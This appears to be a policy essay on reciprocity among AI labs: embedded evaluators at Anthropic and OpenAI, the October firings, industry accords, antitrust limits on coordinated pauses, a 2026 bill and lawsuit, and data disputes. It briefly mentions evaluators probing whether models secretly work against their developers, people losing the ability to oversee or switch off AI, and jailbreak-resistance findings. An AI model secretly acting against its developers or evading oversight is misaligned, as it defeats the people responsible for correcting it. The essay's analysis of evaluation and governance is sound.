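One side publicly announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps. It describes each step in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the other side to respond in kind, but does not make the step conditional on a response. The steps have to be easy to verify and must leave the side taking them able to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the other side takes advantage of a step, the first side resists just enough to restore the balance and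 then tries again.

Unlike tit-for-tat, GRIT gives two sides that are already retaliating a way to stop, because one of them keeps making small concessions for a while even when it gets nothing back.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that events in 1963 broadly fitted the theory. That June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. In August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. But most of the early steps were symbolic, and the Cuban missile crisis the year before had given both leaders a strong reason to reduce tension anyway.

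Anthropic's conduct in September followed much of this pattern. It announced a specific step and acted quickly, without waiting for its rivals. Admitting evaluators also fits Osgood's approach because it carried little risk if no other lab followed, since the evaluators would not work for a competitor.

A step that requires little sacrifice gives rivals little evidence that a lab is reliable. Suppose a lab is 70% sure that a rival is reliable. If 90% of reliable companies and 60% of unreliable ones would admit evaluators, seeing the rival do so would raise the lab's confidence to only about 78%. If 60% of reliable companies but only 10% of unreliable ones would delay releasing a profitable model, seeing a real delay would raise it from 70% to about 93%. On these invented figures, a series of modest steps could help prepare for a joint pause, but the first one would not be enough.

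### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic announced its first partner within a week. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the consulting firm would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

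METR sent six people to Anthropic. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto their published conclusions. It could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. It announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

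- Apollo Research would send six people for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as "scoped rules of access".
- Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
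- METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time from pledge to announcement of access | About five weeks | About nine weeks |
| Scope | Employee-like access for METR | A defined task for each organisation |
| Contact with staff | Direct, by Anthropic's description | With approved staff, and with others through OpenAI |
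| Control over publication | No veto, but some redactions | Redaction of confidential information |

Critics said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

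OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had also acknowledged the lack of standards in September. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's assessors can access source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

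Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the four organisations, but concluded that the programme still fell short of employee-level access. His judgement seems fair. OpenAI reciprocated, but with less than it had promised. Under Osgood's theory, Anthropic should keep going and base the size of its next step on what OpenAI does.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said the company had voluntarily taken first steps towards them (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He did not present the essay as a reward or a penalty for OpenAI. His theory of how a lab influences its rivals relies more on competition than on reciprocity. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and believes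 those companies then become more interested in the practices.

Embedded evaluators may also be a weaker check than either company suggests. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, are inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator working inside Anthropic for much less than its staff earn may hope for a job there, and Anthropic can withdraw the access at will. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory. Until they do, its value depends on whether evaluators publish findings that the labs would prefer to keep private. METR has started to do this with a recent assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, which NPR reported had alarmed people in the field.

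### The October firings

By then, OpenAI's relations with one evaluator had become part of a dispute. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

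The three disputed OpenAI's account and accused it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

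Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can still disclose something the employer's rules forbid, especially if the rules are unclear about what an evaluator may know. OpenAI has not published the messages or the investigation's findings, which would help settle the matter.

The firings could weaken the pledge whichever side is right, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may say less. Korbak later called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He has a personal reason to think badly of the company, but people who never worked there have made the same criticism of the November terms.

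### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The labs also made promises collectively. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) listed the signatories in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

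1. Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and good practices. They all signed at once, so none had to go first, and the accord brought in Google, Meta and Musk's company, which had not matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. However, the accord's standard is lower, because a company can hire an external auditor without giving anyone an employee's access. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

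None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models. The accord creates no new legal requirements either, and Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei considered the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts are the closest thing in either document to a reciprocal duty, since each signatory would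 warn the others and receive their warnings. But the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign it. Neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest US labs, so they have no duty under it to warn anyone.

### Data use in the pledges

None of these promises is conditional on how a rival obtains its data. The Anthropic Institute asked for proof that other labs had stopped, but not for proof that they had stopped distilling Claude. The escape clauses depend on rivals' safeguards or on their position in the race. Neither "Pacing the Frontier" nor the accord's four layers mention data.

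Anthropic has campaigned hard against distillation but did not make its restraint conditional on the issue. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the company called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation in a separate statement on open-weights models, which anyone can download. Anthropic does combine cooperation with restrictions in its approach to China, but the condition there concerns chips. Amodei's November essay recommends pursuing coordination on safety with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls".

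The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes chapters on copyright and on safety and security. Companies that accept the copyright chapter promise, for example, not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data and to respect websites' instructions to crawlers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright provisions. The EU allowed this, which shows that a lab can reject a rule about data and still take on safety duties. However, the copyright chapter protects creators and does not cover distillation by competitors.

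Data disputes could still affect safety agreements, even without a written condition about them. Anthropic's matching pledge does not define what would count as verification, and a lab that thinks a rival is dishonest could demand more proof from that rival than from others. Labs can also decline an agreement without giving a reason.

Embedded evaluators could make such a condition easier to write. Some of OpenAI's assessors can already see training data, where evidence of distillation would appear. If labs promised not to distil one another's models without permission, an evaluator could look for a rival's outputs in that data and report only whether it had found any. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that its evaluators will do this. OpenAI's assignments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and Anthropic regards training information as commercially sensitive.

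## Does antitrust law allow reciprocal safety agreements?

US antitrust law probably allows labs to exchange safety information and test each other's models, but a binding agreement to pause development together could well be illegal. No court has decided either question. The labs' pledges have mostly avoided this legal risk because no lab has promised a rival that it will slow down by a particular amount. An agreement with clear terms and penalties would carry that risk.

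### Agreements and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint ...". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

Companies do not break section 1 merely by acting alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have stayed in its own territory for its own reasons, and the customers had offered no facts suggesting an agreement. A lab may therefore decide on its own to delay a model it considers dangerous, and keep delaying it for as long as a rival does the same.

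But an agreement does not have to be written or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors went along. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy, because each had taken part knowing that the plan involved the others.

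Courts judge agreements by one of two main standards, which Felstead (2025) applies to AI labs in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Some agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

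The boundary between agreements that are illegal per se and those judged under the rule of reason is not fixed. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against the NCAA's limits on televised college football. It applied the rule of reason even though the limits restricted output, because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some rules.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can prosecute a crime. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. If a court found that a three-month pause had cost 20 million subscribers $5 a month each, their loss would be $300 million, and a single lab could owe $900 million.

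### How risky is each kind of agreement?

Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge. His analysis suggests roughly this order, from safest to most dangerous:

| What the labs agree to do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety methods and incident reports | Low | They can leave out prices, customers and release dates |
| Test each other's released models | Low | The testers learn little about future products |
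| Adopt common technical standards | Low to moderate | Standards can help customers but can also shut out smaller rivals |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Moderate | The testers may learn what a rival will launch and when |
| Delay releases or pause development together | High | The agreement restricts output |
| Specialise and stay out of each other's markets | Very high | The agreement divides the market |
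| Set a minimum price to pay for safety work | Very high | The agreement fixes prices |

Good intentions would not make the last two lawful. If two labs agreed to avoid duplicating safety work by having one serve businesses and the other consumers, a court would probably find the agreement illegal without considering whether it improved safety.

Under antitrust law, exchanging information is risky mainly when it helps rivals predict one another's commercial decisions. Limits on what members may use shared information for, like those of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), reduce that risk. They should reassure both a lab that fears misuse by a rival and a judge who suspects collusion. A lab that broke the limits would damage members' trust in one another and their legal defence.

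### Four versions of a pause

The legal risk of a pause depends on how labs arrange it. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing, which has five steps:

1. Evaluators test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
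3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

They described four versions. In the first, labs promise nothing and pause only because of public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this because there is no agreement. But nothing stops a lab from carrying on, either.

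In the second version, the labs sign a contract with one another to hire an outside evaluator, tell the others when a model fails, and pause. This version is the most likely to be illegal per se, because competitors would be promising each other to supply less.

The third version replaces that contract with separate ones between each lab and the same auditor. Each lab promises to pause if the auditor reports that that lab's model, or anyone else's, has failed. Felstead considers this more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and uses objective tests, but one lab's failure would still reduce another's output. Separate contracts may not help much, since the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt separately with the cinema chain.

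In the last version, a law or regulation requires the pause. Labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law, because they are complying with a legal duty.

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a small step towards the third version by giving METR access to their work. Neither has announced that METR's findings about one company would oblige the other to stop. Without such an obligation, the arrangement doesn't restrict either company's output, so it is legally much safer than a mutual pause but also much less useful as a way to bring one about.

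OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent. Felstead points out that this could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

### Safety as a defence

Labs could argue that a pause is reasonable because it prevents a catastrophe. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned engineers from competing on price, which the society argued would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

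The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants could justify a restraint only by arguing that it helped competition, not that competition was bad for their industry. Labs that say a race between them is too dangerous would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI differently because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. The scale of the harm is the better distinction, because a badly built bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, and the society's rule was still struck down.

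Labs would do better to describe a safety agreement as improving their products or making new ones possible. For example, a shared test for dangerous behaviour could help customers compare models and choose a safer one. This argument works well for common standards but less well for a pause, since customers would have no new model to choose during it.

### Terms that make a pause work

The terms that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had agreed to restrict output. Felstead lists these terms as commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection. In the game theory of reciprocity, a clear commitment lets labs recognise a breach, notification and verification let them detect it, and a penalty makes it unprofitable. In court, the commitment would show what the labs had agreed to, and the other terms would show that they took the agreement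 seriously.

Several models that explain how rivals sustain cooperation, including Green and Porter's model of price wars and Bernheim and Whinston's theory of linkage, describe companies colluding against their customers. A joint pause has the same structure as a cartel, though its purpose is different.

The loss of penalties would be particularly expensive. In the earlier example of a pause, mutual cooperation was worth 4 to each lab, exploiting a partner 3 and mutual racing 2, while a lab that paused alone got −7. A lab needed to be at least 90% sure that its rival would comply. Suppose the labs sign a contract under which a cheat pays the other lab 5. Exploiting a partner is now worth −2, and so is pausing alone, because the victim gets compensation. The required level of trust falls to

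(2 − (−2)) / [(4 − (−2)) + (2 − (−2))] = 4/10 = 40%.

US courts do not normally enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so a lab could not rely on that payment if the pause was illegal. It would again need 90%. Antitrust law can therefore make distrust more damaging by removing a substitute for trust.

Labs could practice reciprocity without an agreement. One could pause, watch its rivals and resume if they raced ahead. This is close to tit-for-tat, and *Twombly* suggests that it is legal as long as each lab decides independently. But the labs would have to guess what the others counted as a breach, without negotiating a definition or inspecting one another's work. This makes the cycles of mistaken retaliation described earlier much more likely.

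A lab might try to reduce the guesswork by announcing what it would do if rivals took particular steps. Charles Osgood's method of reducing tension depends on announcements of this kind. They carry some legal risk, because if a rival responds, the exchange can look like an offer and an acceptance. The FTC can challenge even an offer that nobody accepts, because it also has authority over unfair methods of competition. In 2010 it brought a case against the truck rental company U-Haul for inviting a competitor to raise prices.

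Penalties in an information exchange are easier to defend. If the FMF suspended a member for training a product on other members' jailbreak reports, that member might call the suspension a boycott. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat a buyers' cooperative's expulsion of a shop as illegal per se, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. The FMF's six members are far more powerful than a group of stationery shops, so they would be wise to set written grounds for suspension in advance and apply them equally.

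### Guidelines and existing protections

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines, since withdrawn, on collaboration between competitors. They included "safety zones" for arrangements that were very unlikely to harm competition. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Neither would have helped the leading labs much, because a safety agreement works best if it includes nearly all of them.

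The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into whether to issue new guidelines. The research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market think tanks asked for any new guidelines to cover AI safety. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks by early August.

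Labs have some other options in the meantime:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. The act could cover shared safety tests, but it requires a contract and excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause.
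- The Justice Department's business review procedure lets companies ask how it would respond to a specific plan, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. Either can take months. A favourable answer would not stop a customer or a state from suing.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them without violating antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this already covers some exchanges between labs, but the act was not written for dangers such as a model that escapes human control.

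The cybersecurity act's protection was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, so labs can rely on it for later exchanges only if Congress renewed it. An expiry date is a particular problem for reciprocity, since a lab that sends a warning today partly because it expects one next year needs to know that next year's warning will also be legal.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. This is convincing for planned research projects but less so for urgent warnings. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on a rival's model, neither a months-long review nor a formal joint venture is much use.

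### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that exchange information, help one another or coordinate delays in order to deal with any of six risks:

1. A covered nation (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals AI or turns it into a weapon, including through distillation, in a way that seriously threatens national security.
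2. AI helps someone create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI seriously endangers critical infrastructure.
4. People lose much of their ability to oversee AI or switch it off.
5. AI improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above.
6. A system is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of those dangers or that a covered nation directs.

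To qualify for the protection, a company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of the six risks. It would also need reasonable internal controls on the use of shared information for other purposes. Before a coordinated delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to stop conduct that would otherwise violate antitrust law. A court could also stop well-meant conduct that was likely to make the danger worse.

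The word "exclusively" may cause difficulty because a lab that delays a model for safety may also welcome the extra time to find customers or computing power. A plaintiff would look for emails that mentioned such benefits, and the lab would then have to persuade a court that the benefits played no part in its decision. The bill would make safety agreements much less risky, but labs could still be sued over them.

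The condition about internal controls makes legal protection depend partly on respecting a data-use norm. A lab that used a rival's safety reports in its product development could lose its defence against an antitrust claim. That would give it a financial reason to keep its promise even when the rival could not detect a breach, although someone would still have to find evidence during a lawsuit.

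The bill treats distillation and safety as parts of one problem, and Just Security's article explains why they might be. Suppose several US labs have models with similar hacking abilities, and one releases its model only to trusted partners. Chinese labs can still distil those abilities from another lab's model, so limiting access works only if all of these US labs do it. That would require an agreement that looks like a restriction on output. The same legal protection would therefore cover both joint action against distillers and a joint delay for safety.

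But the first category covers only distillation by the four named nations. If SpaceXAI distilled OpenAI's models again, OpenAI and Anthropic could not use that category to organise a joint response. The bill would write into antitrust law the distinction the government already draws between US and Chinese rivals in its accusations. It would help US labs cooperate against Chinese ones, but give US labs no incentive to apply a consistent rule among themselves.

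Senators also tried a faster route, and earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption did not yet protect the labs when four of their customers went to court in September.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four customers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

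The complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The alleged proposal is the 12 September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the alleged acceptances are his rivals' replies.

Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. The plaintiffs cite both remarks, arguing that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

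Public approval of an idea is weak evidence of an agreement to act on it, and Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators does not in itself slow anything down. A careful company would also ask for a waiver if it was unsure of the law and had not yet agreed to anything. US companies may generally lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

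The plaintiffs' best evidence came from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This shows contact between competitors, which was missing in *Twombly*. The contact does little for the plaintiffs if the labs compared safety tests, but it makes their case much stronger if the labs discussed how quickly to release models.

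The case appears to be at an early stage, and press coverage had mentioned no ruling by early December 2026. The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake, so a lab cannot assume that sincerity will protect it from being sued. Even before a ruling, a cautious lawyer might advise an executive not to praise a rival's safety pledge in public, which would make open reciprocity harder.

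### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that uncertainty stops labs from doing things that are probably legal. Just Security's article explains that a lab's lawyers cannot simply let researchers call their counterparts at another company, because the call's legality may depend on exactly what they discuss. Busy researchers may not ask for permission. Startups have fewer lawyers, so the problem may be worse for them. Its authors have an interest in the outcome because they developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors of the July bill.

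They also point to cybersecurity. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate information about cyberattacks. Companies remained unsure, and 20 months later Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing. The exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it gave companies an answer they could rely on.

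Critics doubt the labs' motives. Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His concern makes sense because regulation can keep small competitors out of a market, and an exemption can let the large companies already in it stop competing. The Trump administration made much the same complaint about the companies' request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

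*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse". It proposes a way to structure safety talks without an exemption until Washington provides better leadership.

Antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in November were less hostile but mostly reached the same conclusion. The most common view in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that labs need guidance, not an exemption. One contributor warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because the technology moves quickly and agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. A third wanted direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

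Contributors disagreed about how well current law would handle reciprocal safety agreements. Some thought the rule of reason could already separate genuine cooperation from collusion. One objected that judges or officials would then have to weigh safety against competition, which they are not qualified to do and which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. At least one contributor was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

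Official guidance is probably enough for incident reports and shared tests, where the legal risk is already low and labs mainly need reassurance. It is not enough for a pause, because it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs brought *Buist*. For a pause, labs would need either an exemption or a law requiring them to stop.

A legal requirement has two advantages over an exemption. It would apply to labs that do not want to cooperate, and it would leave the decision about when to slow down with the government instead of the companies that might profit from it. But Congress would have to agree on the danger and write a workable trigger, and in June Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to do so. An exemption would require less of Congress because the labs would work out the details.

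### Is antitrust or distrust the bigger obstacle?

Labs and their lawyers often blame antitrust law for the lack of cooperation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each described it as a barrier, and the FMF's director has testified that it limited what members could discuss about distillation. These statements deserve some weight because in-house lawyers can stop a project. But blaming the law is also convenient, because it lets a lab look willing to cooperate without admitting that it distrusts its competitors, which might offend them.

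If fear of antitrust law is the main obstacle to cooperation, we would expect labs to cooperate freely where the legal risk is low and hold back where it is high. If distrust is the main obstacle, we would expect them to hold back wherever a rival could exploit them, even when the law allows cooperation, and to treat some rivals differently from others.

Legal risk or a lack of trust could explain the absence of a binding joint pause, since a pause is legally dangerous and also requires a great deal of trust. Labs' testing of each other's models is more useful for distinguishing the two explanations. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators kept the 2025 evaluation to released models, but this is hard to square with his view that such testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Lawyers may have been more cautious than the law required, but a lab also has an obvious commercial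 reason not to show a rival its next product.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) suggests more clearly that something other than antitrust law limits cooperation between labs. Six large competitors in the FMF found a legal way to exchange information about their models' weaknesses. SpaceXAI operates under the same law but is not a member, which could be due to distrust or a lack of interest on either side.

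Cybersecurity provides a rough test of what happens when the legal barrier is removed. Sharing through the government's automated system collapsed while the 2015 act was in force. The collapse is little evidence of how rivalry affects sharing, but it shows that companies may share very little even when antitrust law plainly allows it.

The events of September 2026 suggest that antitrust fears did not prevent all talks between labs. OpenAI was talking to two of its main rivals for weeks without an antitrust exemption, and Altman publicly declined to wait for one. The talks produced no published agreement on pace. This may be because the law allowed discussion but not commitment, though distrust among the companies could also explain it.

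On this evidence, antitrust law better explains the lack of binding agreements on pace, and the hesitation over quick, informal contact between researchers, than distrust does. Distrust and ordinary commercial secrecy better explain why labs keep unreleased models to themselves. The Just Security article, which treats antitrust fears as a central obstacle, acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

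If Congress passed the July bill, these explanations would be easier to tell apart. Labs whose lawyers had held them back should start to exchange more within months. If they still refused to let a particular rival test their unreleased models, and they had accused that rival of misusing their data, the case that distrust was the obstacle would be much stronger.

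## Have disputes over data disrupted cooperation on safety so far?

No data dispute seems to have ended a safety agreement between AI labs so far. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that such agreements require consistent data-use norms and reciprocity, because only two of the four main disputes were between labs that were already cooperating on safety.

| Dispute | What happened to safety cooperation | Other explanations |
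|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude (2025) | The labs still publish their joint evaluation, but apparently hold no second one | Competition over coding tools, a feud between chief executives |
| US labs complain of Chinese distillation (2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about it | Commercial interest, government encouragement |
| Musk admits that xAI distilled OpenAI's models (2026) | SpaceXAI stays outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) but joins public pledges | Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a weak safety record |
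| Chinese labs face the same complaints (2026) | They remain outside the US labs' channels | Export controls and other security policy |

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. It compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and requests involving self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

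OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry. It called Anthropic's decision "disappointing considering our API remains available to them", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. (An API is an interface through which software sends requests to a model.) OpenAI had not retaliated by closing its own API to Anthropic.

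Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. An exception like this can stop a data dispute from spreading to safety work, but it is hard to apply. When OpenAI compares how Claude and its own models respond to requests about self-harm, then adjusts its models, it is both doing safety work and improving a competing product. The Decoder reported that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify for this access.

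Anthropic and OpenAI ran their joint evaluation before Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access, and published it afterwards. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* dates the tests to June and early July. WIRED, quoted in jsr6720's *enjoying the tea*, reported that Anthropic revoked the access on a Tuesday, which was 29 July.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic withdraws most of the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI plans to buy it |
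| June and early July | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models |
| 29 July | Anthropic revokes OpenAI's access to Claude |
| Early August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 27 August | Both labs publish their test results |

The cut-off therefore can't explain why the labs tested only released models, and it didn't stop them from publishing. Anthropic was already wary of OpenAI when the labs tested each other's models, and at about the same time it was trying to keep OpenAI from getting Claude. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan attributed the Windsurf decision partly to a shortage of computing power, but added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

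### What the joint evaluation found

Each lab ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported four main results for the Claude models:

- They were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, and slightly better than o3.
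- They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.
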